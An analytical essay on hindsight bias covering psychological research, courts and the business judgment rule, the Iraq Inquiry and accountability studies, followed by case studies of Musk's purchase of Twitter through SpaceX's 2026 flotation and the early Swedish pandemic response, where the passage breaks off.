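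A shift of about ten percentage points in an observer's estimate can reverse a verdict. An observer who lowered their estimate of the $10bn long shot's chance of success from 20% to 10% after it failed would condemn a bet that deserved approval.

Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, explains why people find the result so hard to ignore. A student who reads that the British won probably infers that weapons and training matter more in colonial wars than knowledge of the terrain. Even if the student then disregards the victory, this belief remains, and the student doesn't notice where it came from. The bias may be a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an earlier study by Groß and colleagues in which people who misremembered their old estimates also made better new ones.

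Later studies have mostly confirmed the bias but suggest it is modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about a third of a standard deviation. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Both found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, so the effect for real events may be smaller than these averages.

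Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a success in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and failures in 2024 and 2025. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, the 2025 study, tested 431 people in Brazil and found a pooled effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons. The two failures may not be independent, because both studies also looked at depressive symptoms and their summaries describe the main result in almost the same words.

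### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs distinguish three components of hindsight bias, which researchers measure differently. To measure memory distortion, they need a record of the person's earlier judgment. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Up to six months later, if people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

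Researchers measure perceived inevitability by asking people, for instance, whether they agree that no other outcome was possible under the circumstances, and perceived foreseeability by asking whether the event was easy to predict.

A person can show one component of hindsight bias without the others. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less inevitable and less foreseeable than they had before it happened. A journalist who admits that a company's collapse surprised them may therefore still falsely remember having doubted the company all along.

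Hindsight bias also depends on a person's stake in the decision. According to *Tackling the Monday-Morning Quarterback* (Louie, Rajan and Sibley, 2007), onlookers usually show it about both successes and failures, while deciders show it mainly about their own successes. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who were in control deny that they could have foreseen a failure because this protects their self-esteem. After a takeover goes wrong, the chief executive will tend to think that nobody could have foreseen the failure, while shareholders will tend to think it was predictable. Psychologists would expect both reactions whether or not there were clear warnings, so an outsider should give little weight to either and check whether there were such warnings.

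A good explanation of an event makes hindsight bias worse. Roese and Vohs report that people see an event as more predictable when they can fit it into a coherent story. This is a problem for journalists and historians, whose job is to write such stories.

### Warnings, alternatives and records

The simplest remedy is to warn people about hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 with a case about a city that could pay $100,000 a year to prevent a flood. The flood would do $1m of damage, so the precaution was worth its cost only if the chance of a flood in any year was above 10%. Of the participants who judged the precaution before any flood, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others heard the same evidence as jurors after a flood, and 57% of them found the city negligent. If they had set hindsight aside, that figure should have been about 24%, the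 share who had not rejected the precaution beforehand.

In *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), the judge warned a third group of jurors that it is hard to estimate how likely an event was once it has happened. Their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of jurors who had heard no warning. Fischhoff reached the same conclusion about warnings in general in his review of the field, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, about 400 people misremembered how confident they had been before a task, and training them to judge their own abilities better made no significant difference.

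In a more hopeful recent trial, *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the risk that an offender would commit another crime. Making novices aware of hindsight bias reduced it, and professionals showed no significant bias in the first place. But the trial had only 52 novices and 49 professionals, split among three conditions, so it is weak evidence against the larger body of research. Roese and Vohs report that an early review found less bias among experts, while a later, larger one found no relation between expertise and bias.

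Arguing for other outcomes works better. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which doctors learned a patient's symptoms and the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the rest, though still some. Two or three alternatives are enough. Someone who struggles to think of ten may conclude from the difficulty that nothing else could have happened.

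This remedy may sometimes work for the wrong reason. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people who consider an opposing possibility may simply move their answers towards the middle. That would help an observer whose estimate had risen in hindsight from 50% to 70%. But if the event really had been 90% likely, an observer who moved towards 50% would excuse a decision-maker who had ignored an obvious danger.

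A record made beforehand solves the memory problem, since nobody has to remember what they thought. Rachlinski also cites studies in which people who had assessed each possible outcome in detail before learning the result showed less bias afterwards. But people who read a record after the fact can still notice the one warning that came true and skip the twenty that did not. Showing the record to people who don't know the result would be safer. A board reviewing a failed project could give the original papers to outside engineers, remove anything written later, and ask whether they would have approved it. These engineers would be in the same position as the 76% who judged the flood in advance. This is impossible with a famous decision, because everyone knows how it ended.

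### How courts adapt

Courts cannot make jurors forget, so they often change what jurors hear or the question they answer. Rachlinski set out this view in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (1998) and developed it in the 2000 article. If a railway adds a barrier after an accident, American courts generally do not let the victim use the barrier as proof of negligence. In malpractice cases, they ask whether the doctor followed the profession's custom, which existed before the patient died, rather than whether the death was foreseeable.

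Both methods have drawbacks. Excluding evidence of repairs means losing whatever it could legitimately have shown, and a standard based on custom protects doctors when their whole profession is careless. Rachlinski accepts that courts may overreact.

Courts have not adapted to hindsight bias in every area of law. Rachlinski finds that judges have long been too harsh on trustees whose investments fell in value. He thinks this is because judges usually decide trust cases without a jury, and they notice hindsight bias more easily in jurors than in themselves. This explanation fits company law less well, because Delaware's Court of Chancery also sits without a jury but is famous for protecting directors from hindsight.

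Sanchirico's *Finding Error* (2003) objects that commentators have confused hindsight bias with the rational use of results as evidence of what people knew. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* proposes that a result should count to the extent that it is more likely under one side's account of the facts than under the other's (the likelihood ratio). A bridge's collapse would therefore count in a dispute over whether the engineer inspected it, but hardly at all once both sides agree on what the engineer saw.

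### The business judgment rule

American company law goes further than most fields in refusing to judge decisions by their results. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues has to produce evidence against one of these presumptions, for example that a director had a personal interest in the deal or that the board was grossly negligent in gathering information. In Delaware, directors who lose the presumption usually have to prove the deal was fair.

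Lawyers disagree about what the business judgment rule does. *The Duty of Care and the Business Judgment Rule* distinguishes two readings. The court reviews the decision under the first reading, but holds people liable only for something worse than ordinary negligence. The court does not review the merits under the second reading unless the shareholder shows that one of the rule's conditions was not met.

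Judge Ralph Winter gave the best-known defence of the rule in *Joy v. North*, a 1982 federal appeals court decision. According to StudyBuddy Pro's *Joy v. North*, a summary for law students, he contrasted a driver who misjudges a distance and injures a pedestrian with a company officer who misjudges consumer tastes. The driver will probably have to pay damages, but the officer almost never will. Winter justified this difference by arguing that shareholders choose to risk bad management and can buy other shares if they dislike it. He also thought a court would struggle to reconstruct a business decision years later, when a reasoned choice might look like "a wild hunch". He added that shareholders can spread their money across many companies, so they do not want the law to make directors too cautious.

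Chancellor William Allen, in *Gagliardi v. TriFoods* (1996), also argued that protecting directors who act in good faith is in the shareholders' own interest. Suppose the directors together own 0.1% of the company that is considering the $10bn long shot. Their average gain or loss is:

- if they share only in the company's results: 0.2 × $70m − 0.8 × $10m = +$6m
- if a court would also make them repay any loss: 0.2 × $70m − 0.8 × $10bn ≈ −$8bn

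Directors who might have to repay the loss themselves would turn down a bet worth $6bn to the company. Even a 0.1% chance of having to repay it would deter them, because it would cost them $8m on average.

Winter thought the rule did not protect decisions with a conflict of interest or no business purpose, decisions so bad that the company could not win, or long failures to supervise. In the case itself, a shareholder of a Connecticut bank alleged that its chief executive had lent money to a developer that employed his son. A committee of directors recommended dropping the claims against most of the defendants. The New York Court of Appeals had held in *Auerbach v Bennett* (1979) that courts could check only whether such a committee was independent and had investigated properly. Winter was willing to examine the recommendation itself, because the choice to continue a lawsuit lies in the future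 and hindsight cannot distort it. He asked whether the likely damages, multiplied by the chance of winning, exceeded the cost of continuing. Judge Richard Cardamone dissented, calling this calculation unworkable and preferring to leave business decisions to businessmen.

Critics say that the rule protects careless boards as well as unlucky ones. Cohn (1983), in *Demise of the Director's Duty of Care*, complained that lawsuits over directors' carelessness had produced far more commentary than successful claims. Two years later, the Delaware Supreme Court seemed to answer him in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*. Trans Union's board had agreed to sell the company after a meeting of about two hours, without seeing any written valuation. The sale price was almost 50% above the shares' trading price, a fairly good result, but the court judged the process and held the directors liable for gross negligence.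 In 1986, however, Delaware let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large ones did.

Courts still have some power over boards that fail to monitor risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of an ice-cream maker whose products had killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A court can check this without estimating how likely an outbreak was.

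The arguments for the rule are mostly against making directors pay damages, and they apply much less to criticising directors. A shareholder who votes against a director does not impose a $10bn loss on anyone. A court that dismisses a claim under the rule has usually not decided whether the choice was good, so directors who cite the dismissal as proof of good judgment are claiming too much.

### The Iraq Inquiry

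A public inquiry can examine the merits of a decision that a court would not review. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into Britain's part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq reported in July 2016, after seven years of work. Tony Blair, the prime minister who had taken Britain into the war, told the inquiry that nobody could have known beforehand how difficult the aftermath would be. Chilcot did not agree "that hindsight is required" to recognize those difficulties.

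The inquiry relied on documents from before the invasion, which explicitly identified the risks of internal strife, Iran pursuing its interests in Iraq, regional instability and al-Qaeda activity. In July 2002, officials warned that occupying Iraq could lead to long and costly nation-building, and that American military plans included almost nothing about it. In February 2003, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee advised that an invasion would increase the threat from al-Qaeda.

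Anyone who searches a government's files after a disaster will probably find a warning of it. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote in a study of Pearl Harbor that signals which are clear after the event were obscure and ambiguous before it. The files on Iraq also contained warnings of things that did not happen, such as chemical attacks on the invading troops and a humanitarian crisis on the scale planners feared. If the inquiry had found only one accurate memo among thousands of mistaken ones, Blair's defence would have been good.

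But the prime minister had received these warnings, and in January 2003 he repeated the most important one in a letter to President George W. Bush. He wrote that the biggest risk was fighting among Iraq's rival groups once the invasion had destabilised the regime. An observer can see without hindsight that a leader who had identified this risk should have had a plan for it by the time of the invasion in March. The inquiry found the planning wholly inadequate.

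That criticism also requires less certainty than a criticism of the war itself. As in the flood case, a precaution whose burden is a tenth of the harm it would prevent is worth taking once the chance of that harm is above 10%. So failing to prepare could be a mistake even if Blair thought civil conflict unlikely. The inquiry accepted that Britain could not have prepared for everything, and said only that better planning could have reduced some of the risks. Sweden's Corona Commission had a similar task in judging the government's response to the pandemic.

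### Accountability for process and for results

Leaders who expect an inquiry may decide differently, and how they respond depends on what they expect it to examine. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a research review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that accountability makes people think more carefully only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to know before they make up their minds that they will be explaining themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. They also have to expect that audience to care about accuracy and about how they reached their decision. People who learn only after committing themselves that they will have to explain a decision tend to look for ways to defend it.

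The review favoured accountability for process. A 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had found that this made people less likely to keep putting money into a failing course of action. In later experiments, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) asked people to make predictions from several clues. Those who had to justify their process predicted better than those answerable for results when the clues simply added up, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another, as it often does in politics and business.

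*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compares two kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for following good methods, and the gap grew over time. Those held accountable for their methods were better at sharing useful knowledge. Combining the two produced more accurate forecasts than accountability for methods alone, and better knowledge sharing than accountability for accuracy alone.

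Holding people accountable for results suited the tournament because everyone made many forecasts and soon learned how they turned out. A head of government who goes to war gets a single result, perhaps after leaving office, and much of it may be due to luck.

People held accountable for process can learn to follow the approved steps without thinking, or just for show. The Iraq Inquiry avoided this problem by asking what the government had done about a risk it had identified, which is harder to fake than good records. It seems sensible for most large organisations to judge people mainly on results for frequent decisions, such as pricing or hiring, and mainly on process for rare and very large ones.

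### A verdict that can be scored

Observers can hold themselves to account too, by writing down a dated verdict before the result is known. The verdict should state a probability, a time horizon and the evidence that would change it. It should also name the two or three facts that seem most important, because the students Fischhoff studied changed their minds about those as well. Describing at least one other way events could turn out will make it harder for an observer who rereads the verdict to believe that only one ending was ever possible.

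Suppose a supporter and a critic both write verdicts on the $10bn long shot. The supporter gives it a 20% chance of success and approves, because it breaks even at 12.5%. The critic gives it 5% and objects. The project fails, so their Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

- supporter: (0.20 − 0)² + (0.80 − 1)² = 0.08
- critic: (0.05 − 0)² + (0.95 − 1)² = 0.005

The critic has the better score, as the more pessimistic forecaster always will after a failure. If the project had succeeded, the supporter would have scored 1.28 and the critic 1.805. If the chance really was 20%, their average scores over many such projects would be:

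- supporter: 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32
- critic: 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 1.805 ≈ 0.365

So the supporter would do better in the long run, but one score cannot show that. Observers, like leaders, build a record faster with smaller forecasts, such as whether the company will have a working prototype by June.

The score measures only the forecast. If it emerges that an engineer estimated the chance at 5% in a report the week before the vote, the supporter should withdraw the approval. If no such evidence emerges, the approval should stand, even though the $10bn is gone.

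## A business case: Musk's purchase of Twitter, 2022 to 2026

Observers have published confident verdicts on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter at nearly every stage since 2022, so readers can compare each verdict with what people knew at the time. Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, bought the social network for $44bn. Two years later, most observers thought he and his backers had lost most of their money. By May 2026 the backers had nearly tripled their money on paper, although Twitter's own business had shrunk.

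### October 2022: paying too much

Musk made two choices, six months apart. In April 2022 he agreed to pay $54.20 a share for Twitter, 38% above the price before he revealed that he was buying shares. He did not ask to inspect Twitter's private records first. In July he tried to withdraw, accusing Twitter of understating its number of fake accounts. Twitter sued to enforce the contract, and in October Musk chose to complete the purchase instead of going to trial.

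The price was high by ordinary measures. Twitter had revenue of about $5.1bn in 2021, so Musk paid almost nine times a year's sales for a company that had lost money two years running. Banks lent $13bn of the price, and the interest would cost Twitter more than $1bn a year. Shares in Meta, which owns Facebook, fell by nearly half between the April agreement and the day of the purchase. A week before the purchase, Musk told Tesla's investors that he and his partners were "obviously overpaying", though he thought Twitter could one day be worth ten times as much.

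Signing in April was a poor choice given what Musk knew or could have found out, because he gave up the chance to check what he complained about in July. Completing the purchase in October is easier to defend. The contract let Twitter ask a court to force the sale, so Musk's realistic alternative was to lose a trial and then buy the company anyway. Twitter's directors did well for their shareholders by holding him to the price.

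Musk had also given investors a plan, which leaked in May 2022. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy* (2026) reports that the plan projected revenue of $26.4bn by 2028, including $12bn from advertising and $10bn from subscriptions. Total revenue would have to grow by 27% a year for seven years. Advertising revenue needed to grow by only 15% a year, which was ambitious but not absurd. The subscription target was much harder to believe, because Musk forecast 69 million paying users of Twitter Blue by 2025 at a time when Twitter had fewer than 240 million daily users in total.

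Some backers seem to have bet on Musk himself without studying these figures closely. Messages that came out in the lawsuit show Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, offering "a billion... or whatever you recommend", and Techdirt reports that the investor Marc Andreessen offered $250m with no questions asked.

Musk was worth about $200bn at the time, so he could afford to lose on Twitter. Suppose he put in $25bn, and that it would either triple or vanish. The bet makes money on average if the chance of tripling is above 33%. By Bernoulli's rule, someone with $200bn should take it only if the chance is at least 37%, and someone with $30bn only if it is at least 65%. Musk could reasonably accept odds that would have been reckless for a poorer buyer, but he still needed better than one in three. Little that anyone knew in October 2022 pointed to odds that good, so people who said then that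 he had overpaid were right on the evidence they had.

### 2023 and 2024: the advertisers leave

Musk dismissed most of the staff, loosened the rules on what people could post, and renamed the company X. Many advertisers left. Because X was now private, outsiders could not see its accounts. The best public estimate of its value came from Fidelity, a fund manager that had backed the purchase and publishes the value of its holdings. Fidelity had cut its estimate of the stake's value by 56% by the end of November 2022 and by 79% by August 2024.

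Accounts that became public only in 2026 largely support the pessimistic assessments. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market flotation, reports revenue of $2.96bn in 2023 and $2.62bn in 2024 for the division that contains X. Nearly all of it came from X, so by 2024 revenue was about half of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Advertising revenue fell by $595m in 2024 alone. SpaceX also reports a write-down of $3.8bn in 2023, mainly on the Twitter brand, which Musk had stopped using.

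The dismissals had saved a lot of money, though. Before interest, tax, depreciation and various other charges, the division earned $1.2bn in 2023. It earned only $0.35bn in 2024, but that year it spent $990m more on AI research, about a third of which was depreciation, so X by itself was probably still earning around $1bn. That would not have covered its interest, because the combined companies' interest expense was $1.6bn in 2024, most of it presumably on X's debt.

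At the end of 2024, it was right to call X a bad investment as a social network. It was less clear that its backers had lost most of their money, because Musk had said in November 2023 that X's investors would own a quarter of xAI, the AI company he had founded that March. Outside investors valued xAI at about $50bn in late 2024, so even after some dilution the backers' share could have been worth roughly $10bn, which critics who looked only at Fidelity's figure for X overlooked.

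### March 2025 and February 2026: two mergers

In March 2025 xAI bought X by giving X's owners shares in the merged company. Musk announced that the deal valued xAI at $80bn and X at $33bn after its debts. Musk and his backers had originally invested about $33bn, so on paper their stake was again worth about what they had put in.

That price is almost useless as evidence, both because Musk controlled the two companies and because they merged by exchanging shares, so only the ratio of their values mattered. With X valued at $33bn and xAI at $80bn, X's owners received 29% of the merged company. If Musk had announced values of $66bn and $160bn, they would have received the same 29%, but newspapers could have reported that they had doubled their money.

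The banks' sale of their loans provided better evidence. They had been left holding the $13bn of loans and sold them in early 2025, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* (2026). They got close to face value for most of them, from buyers who were free to refuse. Those buyers evidently expected X to pay its debts, though they may have been counting on Musk to help. The loan prices are much weaker evidence of whether the owners' shares are worth anything.

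In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI in another exchange of shares, which valued xAI at $250bn and SpaceX at $1,000bn. This time the price had some outside support, since investors had reportedly bought xAI shares at a valuation of about $230bn the month before. None of this was evidence that X had recovered, but anyone who had written off the backers' money should now have withdrawn that judgment, because the backers owned part of a company with a large and profitable satellite internet service, Starlink.

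Because Musk controlled all three companies, the accounting rules required SpaceX to record the mergers at the values already in the companies' books, not at either of his valuations. SpaceX added no new goodwill, so if it paid too much for xAI, no later write-down of goodwill will show it.

### May 2026: two opposite verdicts

On 15 May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Backers’ Patience Repaid With $100 Billion SpaceX Stake* reported that X's investors owned a stake in SpaceX that would be worth roughly $100bn, a return of nearly 200%. It also described the broad consensus in the months after the purchase that Musk had overpaid and dragged famous investors into a bad deal. The return works out at about 36% a year. It implies an original investment of about $33.5bn, so the $100bn seems to include Musk's own share.

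A week later Techdirt went through SpaceX's filing and came to the opposite conclusion, comparing Musk's plan with what had happened:

| | Musk's plan in 2022 | Latest figure in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $26.4bn in 2028 | $3.2bn in 2025, including xAI |
| Users paying for Twitter Blue, now X Premium | 69 million in 2025 | 4.4 million in March 2026 |
| Users paying for an unexplained service called "X" | 104 million in 2028 | None, unless it meant Grok, xAI's chatbot, which has 1.9 million |

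Both sets of figures are right. Bloomberg counted what the backers owned, while Techdirt looked at whether Musk had built the business he described to them. The plan runs until 2028, so strictly it has not failed yet, but revenue would have to double every year for three years to reach the target. X has already missed its 2025 subscriber target by more than nine-tenths. According to Social Media Today, fewer than 1% of X's users pay for Premium.

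The return does not fully support the phrase "patience repaid". The backers held shares in a private company, which are hard to sell, so many of them may have had little choice but to wait. The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by large technology companies, more than doubled between October 2022 and the end of 2025, so an ordinary fund tracking it would have earned a good part of the same gain with much less risk. Backers who wanted to bet on Musk could also have tried to buy SpaceX shares directly. These sold privately for about $15 in January 2023, adjusted for a later split, and for $135 at the flotation, nearly nine times as much.

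Anyone who judged the purchase only by its results would have condemned it in 2024 and praised it in May 2026, even though what Musk knew in 2022 had not changed.

### The flotation and the fall

SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026 at $135 a share. The shares opened at $150 (CBS News, *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026) and closed their first day at $161.11 (HNGN, *SpaceX rose 19% in its Nasdaq debut*, 2026), which valued the company at about $2.1 trillion.

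By mid-July the shares were 40% below their peak, according to ABC News' *Why has SpaceX stock continued to fall?* (2026). On 15 July they fell below $135 for the first time, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026). They later recovered, but ended October at $134.72, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Closed October Below IPO Price After 8.7% Five-Session Drop* (2026). On 27 November they traded at $127.44. On 4 December they fell by more than 5% to $131.29, according to *美股异动* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

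At that last price, SpaceX is worth about $1,700bn. If Bloomberg's estimate assumed a company worth $2,000bn, the backers own 5%, now worth about $86bn. That is still a gain of around 155%, and the backers would lose money only if the shares fell below about $51. People who bought at the end of the first day have lost 19%.

A rise or fall in SpaceX's share price is poor evidence about Twitter. As Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Forces Investors to Bet on Musk’s Entangled AI Empire* (2026) pointed out, investors in the flotation had to buy the whole group, including its rockets, satellites and data centres. The entire AI division, which includes X, brought in 17% of the group's revenue in 2025. X could fail completely or double its advertising without moving the shares as much as they moved on an ordinary bad day in December.

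### Whether the gain came as Musk predicted

The backers' gain came mostly from the price investors put on xAI and then on SpaceX, rather than from the advertising and subscriptions that Musk told investors in 2022 would make them rich.

There is very little evidence from 2022 for the possible defence that Twitter was an option on AI, in which case advertising would hardly matter. The figures from Musk's plan include no AI business, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off the rush to invest in AI, a month after he bought Twitter. Techdirt allows that the mysterious "X" subscription might have been an AI service, but what Musk wrote at the time suggests something else. On 4 October 2022 he wrote that buying Twitter would speed up the creation of "X, the everything app", which usually means one app for messages, payments and shopping. The leaked plan projected revenue from payments from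 2023, but *Musk said money doesn’t matter* (Dina, 2026) reports that he launched a payments service, X Money, only shortly before August 2026.

Musk could also have started xAI without Twitter. X gave xAI a large stock of posts for training its models and a place to offer Grok to the public, but AI companies can buy similar things for far less than $44bn. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60m a year for its posts. Buying Twitter was also not a small first stake, since Musk paid the full price at the start. If xAI succeeds, founding it in 2023 was a better decision than buying Twitter.

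The purchase has not clearly succeeded yet. The AI division made an operating loss of $6.4bn in 2025 and another $2.5bn in the first three months of 2026. But Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* reports that Anthropic, a rival AI company, has agreed to pay $1.25bn a month until May 2029 to use xAI's data centres. That is $15bn a year, nearly five times the division's 2025 revenue, although either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. If the deal lasts, the division's revenue might reach $26.4bn in 2028. Most of that would come from renting computers to a competitor, which would hardly prove that Musk was right about Twitter.

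### What Musk's control was worth, and who paid for it

Musk could merge his struggling social network with his AI company and his rocket company, an option few owners have. Before SpaceX's flotation he held 85.1% of its votes, and he also had majority control of X and xAI. The mergers rescued the purchase after the fact, at least for its backers, and part of their gain reflects his power.

Before the rescue, X and xAI together were paying $1.8bn a year in interest on $17.5bn of debt, or about 10%. SpaceX repaid most of this debt with a $20bn short-term loan, which it replaced in June 2026 by selling $25bn of bonds. Outlook Business puts the interest on those bonds at $1.5bn a year, or 6%. At that rate, interest on the old debt would have been about $1.05bn a year, so the merger saved roughly $0.75bn a year. Lenders accepted a lower rate because SpaceX's earnings now stood behind the debt,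 not because X had become a safer borrower. SpaceX's shareholders had therefore taken over the risk.

Those shareholders are also paying for xAI's losses. SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses made a combined operating profit of $3.8bn in 2025, but with the AI division included, the group made an operating loss of $2.6bn. The division's costs that year included a settlement with staff whom Musk had dismissed from Twitter in 2022.

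Whether SpaceX's other shareholders lost by the merger depends on what xAI was really worth. They kept 80% of the merged company. If SpaceX was worth $1,000bn, the value of their shares after the merger was:

- if xAI was worth $250bn: 0.8 × $1,250bn = $1,000bn, so they broke even
- if xAI was worth $150bn: 0.8 × $1,150bn = $920bn, so they lost $80bn
- if xAI was worth $350bn: 0.8 × $1,350bn = $1,080bn, so they gained $80bn

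Musk had large holdings in both companies, so he would have gained on one most of what he lost on the other. A SpaceX engineer who owned no xAI shares had no such protection and could not have outvoted him. The engineer's shares have risen from about $105 at the merger (again adjusted for the split) to $131.29, but nobody knows what they would be worth if SpaceX had never bought xAI. People who bought shares at the flotation have less to complain about, because they could read about the losses and the debt in the filing first.

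Musk can't claim much credit for foreseeing the rescue, because no public document from 2022 shows him planning to merge Twitter with SpaceX. Ellison, one of the backers, offered a billion dollars "or whatever you recommend" and may have reasoned that Musk had other companies and would not let his friends lose. If so, his reasoning was better than the plan for Twitter, and the gain did come the way he expected, but he would need a message from 2022 to prove that this was his reasoning.

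### If the aim was influence

Everything so far assumes that Musk wanted to make money. In April 2022, on the day his offer became public, he told a conference audience that he didn't care about the economics at all, and that a trusted and inclusive public platform mattered to the future of civilisation. On the day he completed the purchase, he wrote to advertisers that he hadn't done it to make more money. He made both statements at the time, so he did not invent them later to excuse the losses. But in the same months he was showing investors a plan for $26.4bn of revenue. Most likely, he had both aims and most of his backers wanted only to make money.

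If Musk mainly wanted political influence, the lost advertising revenue was part of the price, and with $200bn he could afford it. He restored Donald Trump's account, used his own account to campaign for Trump in 2024, and then spent several months in the new administration cutting the federal workforce. In October 2026, *Elon Musk is back at the center of everything* (Hoffman, 2026) still described him as turning up in the middle of consequential events.

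It is hard to tell how much of this he owes to owning X. He was already one of the most followed people on Twitter, and among the richest in the world, before he bought it. He also gave more than $250m to the 2024 campaign, less than 1% of what Twitter cost, and donations on that scale buy access to a president whether or not the donor owns a social network. To call the purchase good value as a route to influence, a judge would need to estimate how much X added to the effect of the money, which can't be done from the election result alone.

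Control of public debate is a separate aim, and Musk achieved less of it than his critics feared or his admirers hoped. He can decide which posts X promotes and whom it bans, but he can't make people stay, and many who left have joined rivals such as Threads and Bluesky. The purchase has gone badly when judged by his stated aim of a platform that everyone trusts, since the departure of so many users and advertisers is a sign of distrust.

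People who think no single person should have this kind of power will object to the purchase more the more it succeeded. They are judging Musk's aims, so the $100bn is irrelevant to their objection.

### What is still undecided

The backers' gain is still mostly on paper, and the shares they hold may soon change. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, its chair, Robyn Denholm, confirmed that she leads a committee weighing a merger with SpaceX. 金融界 reports that the two sides have no agreement, and that Musk has called the merger a good idea but is staying out of the talks because of his conflict of interest. If the merger goes ahead as another exchange of shares, Tesla's shareholders will take on part of X's debts and xAI's losses, and any gain will be even harder to trace back to Twitter.

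An observer who wants a checkable verdict should therefore set its terms now. The end of 2028 is a natural deadline because Musk chose it for his plan. Based on the figures so far, the chance that X's advertising and subscriptions will bring in the promised $22bn that year is surely below 2%. The chance that the backers' stake will still be worth more than they paid is perhaps 85%, since SpaceX would have to lose about three-fifths of its value to wipe out the gain. The chance that they will have beaten an ordinary index fund is much closer to 50%.

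## A policy case: Sweden's response to the pandemic from 2020

Opinions of Sweden's response to COVID-19 have changed about as much as opinions of Musk's purchase of Twitter. By July 2020 Sweden had more than 11 times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as Norway, and foreign newspapers were citing it as a warning. By the end of 2022 the two countries had about the same rate of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without a pandemic).

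### What Sweden chose, and why

Denmark and Norway brought in strict measures on 11 and 12 March 2020, including school closures, and Finland followed a few days later. Sweden relied mainly on advice. The Public Health Agency asked people to keep their distance, avoid unnecessary travel and stay at home if they felt ill. Its chief epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, became the policy's main public spokesman. Older pupils and university students switched to distance learning, but restaurants, shops and schools for under-16s stayed open. The few legal bans covered entry to the country, gatherings of more than 500 people (50 from 29 March) and, from 1 April, visits to care homes. The government could have overruled the agency but mostly followed it.

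Sweden differed less from its neighbours than the word "lockdown" suggests. Mobile phone data show that Swedes were already moving around less before the agency asked them to. *The aftermath of COVID-19* (Burström, Hemström and colleagues, 2024) cites an Oxford index of how strict governments were. Sweden, Norway and Finland averaged about the same on the index from March to June 2020, but Sweden scored lower in March and April, so the main difference was in timing.

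Tegnell gave his reasons at the time. According to Prospect's *The twisty tale of Dr Tegnell* (2020), he said in March that people would soon tire of lockdowns, that closing schools would harm children and keep their parents from work, and that vaccines were at least a year away. He therefore wanted measures that people could live with for a long time. In April he told Paterlini (*‘Closing Borders Is Ridiculous’*, 2020) that Swedish law gave little scope for closing cities and that almost no country had published an analysis of what lockdowns would achieve.

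He also said that every country would have to reach herd immunity "in one way or another", meaning that enough people would become immune to limit the spread. The agency never officially made this its aim. Lindström's *The COVID-19 pandemic and the Swedish strategy* (2020) shows how dangerous an aim it would have been on the evidence then available. Early studies suggested that between 0.25% and 3% of infected people would die. If 60% of Sweden's 10.2 million people caught the virus, the number of deaths would be:

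- at 0.25%: 6.12 million × 0.0025 ≈ 15,000
- at 3%: 6.12 million × 0.03 ≈ 184,000

The total would be lower if Sweden could keep the virus away from old people, so the policy depended heavily on doing that.

### The verdicts of 2020

On 14 April, 22 researchers attacked the policy in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. They called the agency's staff "talentless officials", according to Research Professional News' *Anders Tegnell dismisses suggestions he erred on Covid-19 response*, and asked the prime minister to step in. Sweden then had 131 deaths per million people, compared with 55 in Denmark and 14 in Finland. By 5 July, Sweden's death rate was 11.5 times Norway's, 9.1 times Finland's and 5.1 times Denmark's, according to *A comparison of COVID-19 epidemiological indicators in Sweden, Norway, Denmark, and Finland*.

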